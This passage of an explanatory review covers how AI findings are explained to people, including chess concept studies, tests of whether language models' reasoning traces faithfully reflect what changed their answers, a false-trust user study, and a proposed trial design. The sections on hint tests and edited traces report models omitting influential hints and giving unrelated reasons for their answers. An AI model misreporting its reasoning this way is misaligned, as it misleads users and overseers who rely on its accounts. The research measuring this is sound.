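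These explanations are easier to check, but many of the properties are familiar, such as having more material or two bishops. Press and Golubev also say their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning. Fifteen titled players preferred the new method's explanations in 59.9 per cent of choices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (48.5 to 70.9) includes an even split. The players didn't have to solve positions afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether anyone learned from the explanations.

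### Beyond chess

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the grandmaster study or used the whole method in a scientific field, where the need may be greater. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares chess engines, whose moves people trust because the engines win, with future scientific theories that might predict accurately without anyone understanding them. Brinkmann and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has not yet given scientists new intuitions the way game-playing programs have given players new ideas.

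Chess suits the method unusually well because researchers can estimate what people already know from centuries of recorded games, and AlphaZero's search supplies preferred and rejected plans to compare. Many scientific models make a single prediction and do not search through plans. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) also found that human concepts become harder to identify in the deeper layers of a chess network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they identified concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. The deeper layers might contain unfamiliar knowledge, or familiar knowledge in a form that is harder to extract.

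A chess player can also test a new idea within minutes by analysing the position or playing it out against an engine. A chemist who studied which reactions an AI system chooses for making a drug might learn to make the same choices, but would still have to run the reactions in a laboratory to find out whether they worked.

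## A model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer

Language models, unlike AlphaZero, can explain almost any answer in words, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

Suppose a student asks how long the Earth's year would last if the Sun had twice its mass, and a language model answers 258 days. The student might see a reasoning trace, which is the text that many models now write before they answer, often with false starts and repeated checks. Or they might see a shorter summary of the trace, or a justification that the model wrote after the answer, such as a tidy derivation from Newton's law.

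If readers treat the trace as an account of how the model got its answer, the trace has to be faithful to the model's computation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the trace. A summary has to keep the content of the trace, and it inherits any unfaithfulness in it. A justification has to be accurate about whatever it describes. "The year is shorter because a heavier Sun pulls harder" is a claim about planets and has to be true of them, whereas "I divided the present year by √2" describes the model's computation and has to be faithful to that.

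### The hint test

To test a heatmap, researchers delete its bright parts and watch the output. The standard test of written reasoning is similar. Researchers change something that affects the answer and check whether the text mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
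3. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges the professor.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and others found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged such hints in 25 per cent of the cases where they had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The average rate of acknowledgement was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly double its earlier result. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new test accepted a broader kind of acknowledgement.

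The rate also depends on the hint and on how the reasoning is judged. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge. A second method used a program to search for telltale words such as "professor" and three other language models to judge traces that contained none of these words.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
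| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's hint because the word search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Nearly every trace seems to have mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half relied on the hint.

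The low rate in the first row may be partly an artefact. That hint changed only about 11 per cent of answers, compared with 54 per cent for the stolen key. Rewording a question probably changes some answers, and a few of these will match the hinted option by chance. Such matches would make up a larger share of the 650 cases than of the stolen-key cases, and in those matches the hint had no influence to report.

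*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects more generally that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to consider option C, and the steps it then writes might determine the answer. The written reasoning would be incomplete but not false. The hint test is therefore better at finding omissions than at showing that the written steps did not affect the answer.

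Readers who see only the final answer miss much more. By a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed them. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The prompt asked the models to choose an option and not to explain the choice, so these gaps are weaker evidence of concealment than they may seem. Still, a trace can contain the most important fact about an answer while the text the user sees leaves it out.

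### Changing the reasoning

A more direct test is to alter the trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Over 99 per cent of the lists included the expected item, in this example Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the trace ruling him out, either for a hostile reason (hatred of humans) or for a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name). The expected item now appeared in only 7 to 44 per cent of lists, depending on the model and the reason, which shows that the traces influenced the answers.

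The justifications were much less faithful. When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models disclosed the hostile reason in 1 to 18 per cent of responses. They disclosed the plausible one in 14 per cent (Qwen3-8B), 35 per cent (DeepSeek-R1) and 71 per cent (Qwen3-235B). Otherwise they usually gave an unrelated reason, such as a wish to cover a range of fields.

These percentages may be too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up responses, which is the total number of altered traces, so they seem to have asked why Einstein was missing even when he was on the list. Counting only the lists that left him out could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons to as much as 63 per cent, but its rate for hostile reasons would still be at most about 7 per cent.

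Even if a trace influences the answer, readers may misunderstand how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed one sentence at a time from traces about simple maths problems and had the model rewrite the next sentence. They then asked 80 graduates which of four earlier sentences would, if removed, change a later one. The graduates chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

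In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." It depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model went on to something else. Most people would expect the earlier sentence that gave the distance to matter, but removing it changed nothing because the model could still read the distance in the problem. The test therefore measured what makes a model write a particular sentence at a particular point, not what the solution logically depends on. A reader could fail the test and still learn the mathematics from the trace.

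### The false-trust study

In May 2026, Palod and colleagues tested how these texts affect readers who cannot check the answer. They recruited high school graduates online and assigned 25 to each of five formats. Each person saw eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

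The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw DeepSeek-R1's trace, and the third a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth saw a justification by another model, DeepSeek V3, which was told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth saw a paired explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

For example, one problem asked for the value of this integral:

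∫ *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *e*ˣ) d*x*, from −π/2 to π/2

The AI's answer, π²/4 − 2, was right. The trace contained the derivation and several rechecks of the main step, while the justification gave a clean derivation. The paired explanation also gave the derivation, then listed possible mistakes. For example, a wrong sign in the last integration would give π²/4 + 2, which was another of the options. Readers who can do that integration can check the sign themselves, but others learn only that mistakes are possible.

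| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 56.2% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.3% |
| Paired explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

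Palod and colleagues' figures do not support the sharp contrast they draw between types of explanation. They conclude that traces and justifications are persuasive but not informative, and that only the paired explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the trace and the paired explanation tied for the most correct judgements. People who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. False trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation (47.3 per cent), compared with 41.9 per cent with the trace and 40.9 per cent with the paired explanation.

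People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the paired explanation, but this result is too weak to show that paired explanations work better than traces. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points between two groups. The largest difference between groups was 11 points, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. Their result is a reason to test paired explanations on more people.

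### Persuading and informing

An explanation persuades people if they accept more answers after reading it, and informs them if it widens the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. An explanation can persuade without informing because a model can write an equally fluent case for either kind of answer. DeepSeek V3's instructions described every answer as correct, so for half the problems it had to justify a wrong answer. People accepted wrong answers most often after reading these justifications, although they also accepted more right ones.

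Traces may give readers more information, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote them while still looking for an answer. In 43.5 per cent of cases, participants said the trace had not helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 36 per cent of the answers in those cases, and 67 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers, but only 56 per cent of their judgements were correct. Perhaps a muddled trace is a useful warning, much as Tao thinks visible struggle in a proof shows readers where to slow down. People may also have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

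Participants again felt that they understood more from the more polished text. They said that the justification had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the trace. Yet DeepSeek V3 wrote the justification from only the problem and the answer, so it could match DeepSeek-R1's reasoning only by coincidence. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers likewise found raw traces harder to follow (3.46 out of 5) than summaries (4.54) or explanations written afterwards (4.28). The LLM judges in Ai and colleagues' circuits trial similarly favoured well-structured explanations that did not measurably help people.

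Which format is best also depends on how often the AI is right. If 90 per cent of its answers were correct, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, about 72 per cent of their judgements would be correct with the trace and 66 per cent with the paired explanation. The paired explanation does worse here because it makes people reject more right answers. Accepting every answer would make 90 per cent of judgements correct. Discouraging acceptance is worthwhile mainly when the AI is often wrong or its mistakes have serious consequences.

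Other experiments have had mixed results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to factual questions, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced their reliance on wrong ones. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering questions from the American law school admission test did best with explanations by a language model, which led to the highest rates of both agreeing with the AI's correct answers (89.2 per cent) and recovering from its mistakes (47.5 per cent). This may be because such questions contain most of what a reader needs to check an argument, whereas a physics exam problem requires outside knowledge.

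### Solving the next problem alone

Palod and colleagues asked people only to judge the AI's answers, so their study does not show whether anyone could then solve a similar problem. Nobody appears to have tested this with traces or paired explanations, but there is some evidence about explanations of a known answer.

Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, had people practise high school maths problems and then answer new, similar questions without help. In the first experiment, with 1,200 participants, some saw only the correct answers during practice and others also saw explanations by GPT-4. The explanations improved scores on the unaided test, most of all for people who had tried each problem before reading the explanation. People also adopted the strategies they had read about, which suggests that they learned a method rather than just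 remembering answers.

A second experiment included explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who read these learned less than people who read correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answer. This result is plausible if the method was sound and only the arithmetic was wrong. An explanation can be poor evidence for its answer and still teach something, although one with a wrong method might seriously harm learning.

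It is a low standard for an explanation to help people more than seeing the answer alone. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) proposes the stricter standard that help from a language model should beat a good generic explanation of the correct solution.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners either no feedback on 12 maths problems or feedback with errors in none, half or all of it. Learning gains were significantly higher than with no feedback when all the feedback was accurate and when all of it contained errors, but not when half of it did. Learners whose feedback always contained errors were more confused and spent longer on the task, and the researchers suggest that they noticed the errors and thought harder. This is plausible, but the test after the lesson used the same questions as the test before it. Some of the gain may therefore have come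 from remembering those questions, and the trial does not show whether the learners could have solved new ones.

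## Designing a trial that compares forms of explanation

Most experiments on people have each tested one form of explanation, using different topics and questions, so their results don't show which form works best. To find out, researchers would have to explain the same finding in every form and give all readers the same tests.

The closest precedent is a small study by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, which gave 236 people a model's predictions of house prices. One group got no explanation, another got scores for how much each feature mattered, and two got counterfactuals, which named either a single set of changes that would have altered the prediction or a range of them. While the explanations were visible, only people with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the control group. The three kinds of explanation did not differ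 significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior. After the explanations were removed, none of the groups differed. With about 59 people in each group, the study could easily have missed differences smaller than half a standard deviation.

### A new finding with a known answer

The finding must be new to participants, but the researchers must know its consequences. A simulated world can meet both requirements. Suppose a star and its planets exist in a two-dimensional world, and an AI system discovers from simulated observations that a planet's orbital period is proportional to its distance from the star. A planet four times as far out takes four times as long to orbit, compared with eight times in our world.

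The reason is how gravity spreads. In a flat world, the star's pull spreads around a circle. At twice the distance the circle is twice as long, so the pull is half as strong. Let *M* be the star's mass, *a* the planet's distance, *T* its period and *k* a constant. The pull gives the planet an acceleration of *kM*/*a*, and a circular orbit requires 4π²*a*/*T*², as it does in our world. Setting these equal gives

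*T* = 2π*a*/√(*kM*)

The planet's own mass makes no difference, because the star pulls a heavier planet harder but that planet is also harder to move.

The simulation gives an exact answer to every question, and a false belief about a flat world harms nobody. Lay readers and students could both take part. Physicists could derive the result in minutes, so specialists would need a real finding from their own field that a laboratory has confirmed but not yet published. However, people may read about an invented world less carefully than about their own illness.

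### The groups

Every participant would get the same short table of observations and the same amount of time. One control group would get no explanation, and the other would get a text that explains nothing but is as long as the mechanistic account. Each of the other participants would get one of the eight forms, and half of the readers of each form would get a version with a planted error.

| Group | Correct version | Version with the planted error |
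|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Observations only | None |
| Empty text | Mentions distance, mass and period but not how they are related | None |
| Mechanistic account | The pull spreads around a circle; the star pulls heavier planets harder, but they are harder to move | The star pulls every planet equally hard, so heavier ones move more slowly |
| Equation | *T* = 2π*a*/√(*kM*) | *T* = 2π*a*√*m*/√(*kM*), where *m* is the planet's mass |
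| Derivation | The steps from the pull to the equation | The same steps, but with a force that ignores the planet's mass |
| Visualisation | A plot of period against distance, with one line for all planets and a lower line for a heavier star | A separate, higher line for heavy planets |
| Simplification | "Twice as far out, a planet takes twice as long, however heavy it is. A heavier star shortens the time." | "Heavier planets take longer." |
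| Rule | Double the distance, double the period; make the star four times as heavy, halve it; ignore the planet's mass | Make the planet four times as heavy, double the period |
| Examples | Pairs of planets that differ only in distance, their own mass or their star's mass | In one pair, the heavier planet takes longer |
| Written reasoning | A language model's reasoning as it works out one planet's period | Reasoning in which the model made the same mistake |

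Every correct version covers the effects of distance, the star's mass and the planet's mass. If the plot left out the star's mass, its readers would do worse on questions about the star because they lacked a fact, and the trial would be comparing content instead of form. Only some versions explain why these effects occur. The trial should keep this difference, because a rule given with its reason would partly be a mechanistic account.

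To catch mistakes like the one in the circuits trial, someone who did not write the explanations should first try to answer the test questions using each correct version.

The trial would leave out interactive explanations, such as proofs with sliders. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) criticises the assumption that people understand an explanation just by receiving it, which it calls "spoon feeding". A form that does badly when people only read it might do better if they could explore it.

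### Two control groups

The group without explanations shows what people learn from the observations alone. The trials of machine-learned rules had such a group, but the heatmap experiment did not. The text that explains nothing shows how much of an explanation's effect comes from just having something to read.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used both controls. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age for people in invented cases to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group of 63 got nothing else. Another 63 also got "placebic" explanations, which restated what they already knew. When the best age was 70, for example, they read that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The last 63 got "actionable" explanations, which gave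 a reason. For the same case, they read that people with long lives should file later to get larger monthly payments.

Participants then chose ages in ten new cases without help. Their choices were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after placebic ones. Actionable explanations were significantly better than placebic ones (*p* = .0025) but not significantly better than none (*p* = .073). Actionable explanations did better than both on a second measure, bonus payments for accuracy.

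If Shymanski and colleagues had used only the placebic control, the benefit of reasons would have looked larger and more certain, perhaps because the empty texts were slightly distracting. The comparison with no explanation does not show that reasons failed to help. The difference of 0.35 years is about 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the published test statistics, and a trial with groups of 63 would fail to detect a difference of that size about 40 per cent of the time.

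The two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This is the main evidence that explanations can satisfy people without informing them. But two of the three statements on that scale were about enjoying the agent or working with it, which people could do without thinking they had learned anything. Ratings of how much the explanations had helped were inconclusive, because the two groups were neither significantly different nor significantly equivalent. People given placebic explanations were also no more satisfied with their practice than people given no explanation.

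### The planted error

*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) provides a precedent for the planted error. The researchers randomly assigned 149 physics learners to watch one of two videos about force, designed to be equally easy to follow. One was correct, and the other taught common misconceptions, such as that a moving object stores force and stops when it runs out. People who watched the incorrect video acquired more misconceptions and fewer correct ideas, but believed just as strongly that they had understood. The researchers measured this belief partly by asking whether people thought they needed further teaching, a question that would also be useful in the new trial.

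The error in the flat world also fits everyday experience, since heavy things are usually hard to get moving. Someone who believes it will expect a planet four times as heavy to take twice as long to orbit. The table of observations would include two planets at the same distance with equal periods, one four times as heavy as the other, so a careful reader of any form of the explanation could catch the mistake.

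The researchers would ask every reader what, if anything, was wrong in the explanation. They need answers from readers of the correct versions too, because some people object to everything. If 60 per cent of readers of the faulty plot identified the false claim, but 25 per cent of readers of the correct plot also objected to what it showed about the planet's mass, the plot would score 35 points for error detection. The researchers should ask this question after the what-if questions, so that it doesn't make readers suspicious while they are still learning.

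*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* treats explaining a claim and challenging it as separate abilities, so a trial should score error detection separately. A student might reproduce a faulty derivation perfectly without questioning it.

### What each outcome can show

| Outcome | Example | What success shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-if questions, with the explanation in view | What happens to the period if the star becomes four times as heavy and the planet stays at the same distance? (It halves.) | People can apply the explanation to new conditions | That they know the reason, or could answer without the text |
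| Transfer test, without the explanation | How bright is a lamp at three times the distance, if its light also stays in the flat world? (One-third as bright.) | People took away an idea that applies beyond orbits | Which part of the explanation gave them the idea |
| Error detection | Is anything in the explanation wrong? | People can check a claim against evidence | That they would notice other kinds of error |
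| Delayed retest, two weeks later | New questions of both earlier kinds | The learning lasted | How well people would do if they could consult the explanation again |
| Perceived understanding | From 1 to 7, how well do you understand why distant planets take longer? | How confident people feel | That they understand |

A what-if question must be precise enough to have a right answer. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes *WhatIfBench*, a set of such questions for testing language models, which includes only questions that state the changed condition explicitly and are precise enough to score. The questions should also cover several conditions. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, whom de Jong and De Haro cite, measure understanding by the range and accuracy of a person's what-if answers, so someone who can answer only questions about distance understands less than someone who can also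 answer questions about both masses.

Even an expert can get the right answer for the wrong reason. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes how Isaac Newton correctly calculated in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was most likely. But his explanation in words was wrong, and would have led to wrong answers for slightly different problems. On a test with only the original question, he would have seemed to understand why his answer was right.

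The lamp question favours the mechanistic account, the only form that has to mention how the pull spreads. The transfer test should therefore also include problems closer to orbits, such as how the periods of a planet's moons depend on their distance from it. A reader of the equation or the rule could work this out by treating the planet as the star. Failure on the lamp question would be weak evidence that someone had not understood orbits, since they may have missed the resemblance between light and gravity.

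Some people will not return for the retest. If those who found the equation baffling were the most likely to drop out, the equation would seem to help more after two weeks than it did. The researchers should report how many people each group lost and how those people scored on the first day.

### Illusions of understanding

Perceived understanding is worth measuring because people often think they understand more than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method, in which participants rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.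 Across variations of this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures.

Later studies have found the same illusion. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. In an international survey reported in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70 per cent of people thought they could explain climate change, but only 41 per cent could then pick out the accepted definition and explanation from three options each. Michael Chromik and others found in 2021 that AI explanations can have a similar effect. People in their study rated their own understanding lower after a test.

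In the new trial, people should therefore rate their understanding twice, before and after the what-if questions. A large fall would suggest that a form of explanation had made people overconfident. But Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain how a zip works also made people report knowing less about how snow forms. A fall may thus reflect a general loss of confidence. Participants could also rate their understanding of an unrelated topic both times, and the researchers could subtract any fall in that rating from the fall in the main one.

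The wording of the rating question matters too. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a person asked how well they understand the planets' periods might think only of calculating them, so the question should ask how well they understand why the planets have those periods.

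Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists who trust AI tools are prone to the illusion of explanatory depth. They cite experiments on other people. In one, participants who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it higher, although they had learned nothing about the phenomenon itself. In others, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. Researchers running the trial should therefore tell every group, including the controls, the same thing about the AI system that made the discovery. Otherwise, merely hearing that a machine had solved the problem could raise perceived understanding in some groups and not others.

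Messeri and Crockett also describe two illusions that this trial could not detect. Scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, or they may believe the tools have no point of view. Both illusions concern how a whole field chooses its questions and whose perspectives it includes, so researchers would have to study them over years.

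### How many people

Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the difference is real. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² ≈ 15.7/*d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. A corresponding formula for percentages gives the last row of this table.

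| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 63 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 174 |
| A rise from 44.3 to 48.2 per cent on one yes-or-no outcome | 2,560 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. With groups of 40, like the smallest in the circuits trial, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

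The rise in the last row is the average gain in Google's simplification trial. Detecting it takes so many people because a single right-or-wrong answer contains little information about a person. Asking each person more questions lowers the number needed. If everyone answered ten, and any two answers by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, about 490 people per group would be enough.

Testing whether a planted error does more harm in one form of explanation than in another takes more people than comparing two groups. Suppose the error lowers scores by 0.5 standard deviations among readers of the plot and by 0.2 among readers of the derivation. The difference between these effects, 0.3, is an interaction. Its estimate combines the chance error in four averages instead of two, and each average comes from half as many people if the total stays the same. This doubles the standard error, so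 an interaction as large as a main effect needs four times the total sample. For a difference of 0.3, the total rises from about 350 people to about 1,400. An interaction half as large as the main effect would need 16 times the original total.

Comparing eight forms with a control means running eight tests, so even if none of the forms worked, the probability of at least one significant result could be as high as a third. Dividing the 5 per cent significance level by eight would prevent this but raise the requirement from 174 to about 284 people per group. The researchers could instead name one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration because it helps scientists notice when they understand less than they think.

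### Sampling texts and questions

The calculations so far ignore differences between examples of the same form, though some derivations are clearer than others. If thousands of people read one derivation and one plot, the researchers would know precisely which of those two worked better, but not whether derivations generally work better than plots. The study by Kulgemeyer and Wittwer has this limitation because it used only one video of each kind.

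The remedy is to use many findings, each explained in every form, and to give each participant one of them. The flat world could be one of two dozen invented worlds. Suppose average scores vary between texts of the same form by 0.2 standard deviations, which is only a guess. With *k* findings and *n* people per group, the variance of the difference between two forms is

2(0.2²/*k* + 1/*n*)

Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term. To detect a difference of 0.3 with 80 per cent power, the trial would need roughly these numbers:

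| Findings | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 6 | No number is enough |
| 12 | 417 |
| 24 | 246 |
| 48 | 204 |

Twenty-four findings look like a reasonable compromise. Each finding needs eight forms of explanation, with a correct and a faulty version of each, so the researchers would have to prepare 384 explanations. AI systems could draft them, but people would have to check them. Counting the correct and faulty versions separately, the trial would have 18 groups of 246 people, or about 4,400 people in total, slightly fewer than Google recruited. The smallest interaction it could detect would be about 0.36 at best. Researchers who could not recruit this many people should drop some forms and keep the groups large.

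A trial needs to sample questions for the same reason. If Google's trial had included only its question about lung disease, the gain from simplification would have looked ten times as large. Each finding should have several questions, preferably written by people who have not seen the explanations.

The analysis must allow for variation between people, texts and questions. Röber and colleagues allowed only for differences between participants, so their significance tests support conclusions about other people who see the same houses and explanations, but not necessarily about other houses.

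### Specialists

A trial of this size is impossible with specialists, because a finding in a narrow field may have only a few dozen qualified readers, and most of them are busy.

In a crossover design, each person tries several forms of explanation. This requires fewer people because comparing each person with themselves removes much of the variation between good and poor test-takers. People cannot unlearn a finding, so each form has to explain a different one. One biologist might read a mechanistic account of finding A and see a plot of finding B, while another sees a plot of A and reads a mechanistic account of B. If people's scores under two forms correlate at 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.3 takes about 87 people in total, compared with about 350 in separate groups. With 24 people, the design could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 or more. These figures ignore variation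 between texts, so the true requirements are higher.

In a crossover design, unlike one with separate groups, reading one explanation can also affect how a person reads the next. A biologist who has just read a mechanistic account may look for a mechanism in the next plot, and one who has found a planted error will be more alert to errors afterwards. Varying the order spreads these effects across the forms but does not remove them. The researchers can compare scores for only the first finding each person read, which nothing earlier could have affected, but this loses most of the statistical power gained from the crossover design.

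When only a few specialists take part, the best option may be a case series, which follows each person closely and reports their results separately. The grandmaster test was close to this but had no control. Suppose a chemist agrees to study 12 unpublished findings over several weeks. The researchers randomly choose six to explain and provide empty texts for the others. If the chemist then solves the problems for all six explained findings and none of the rest, the explanations almost certainly helped. There are 924 ways to choose six findings from 12, so the chance of getting this result by luck is 1 in 924.

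This would be strong evidence about one chemist, and similar results from three or four others would make it more persuasive. The researchers could also ask each chemist to think aloud, which might reveal how the explanation helped. But a case series cannot show how many other chemists would benefit, especially since people who volunteer for weeks of tests are probably unusually interested in the answers.
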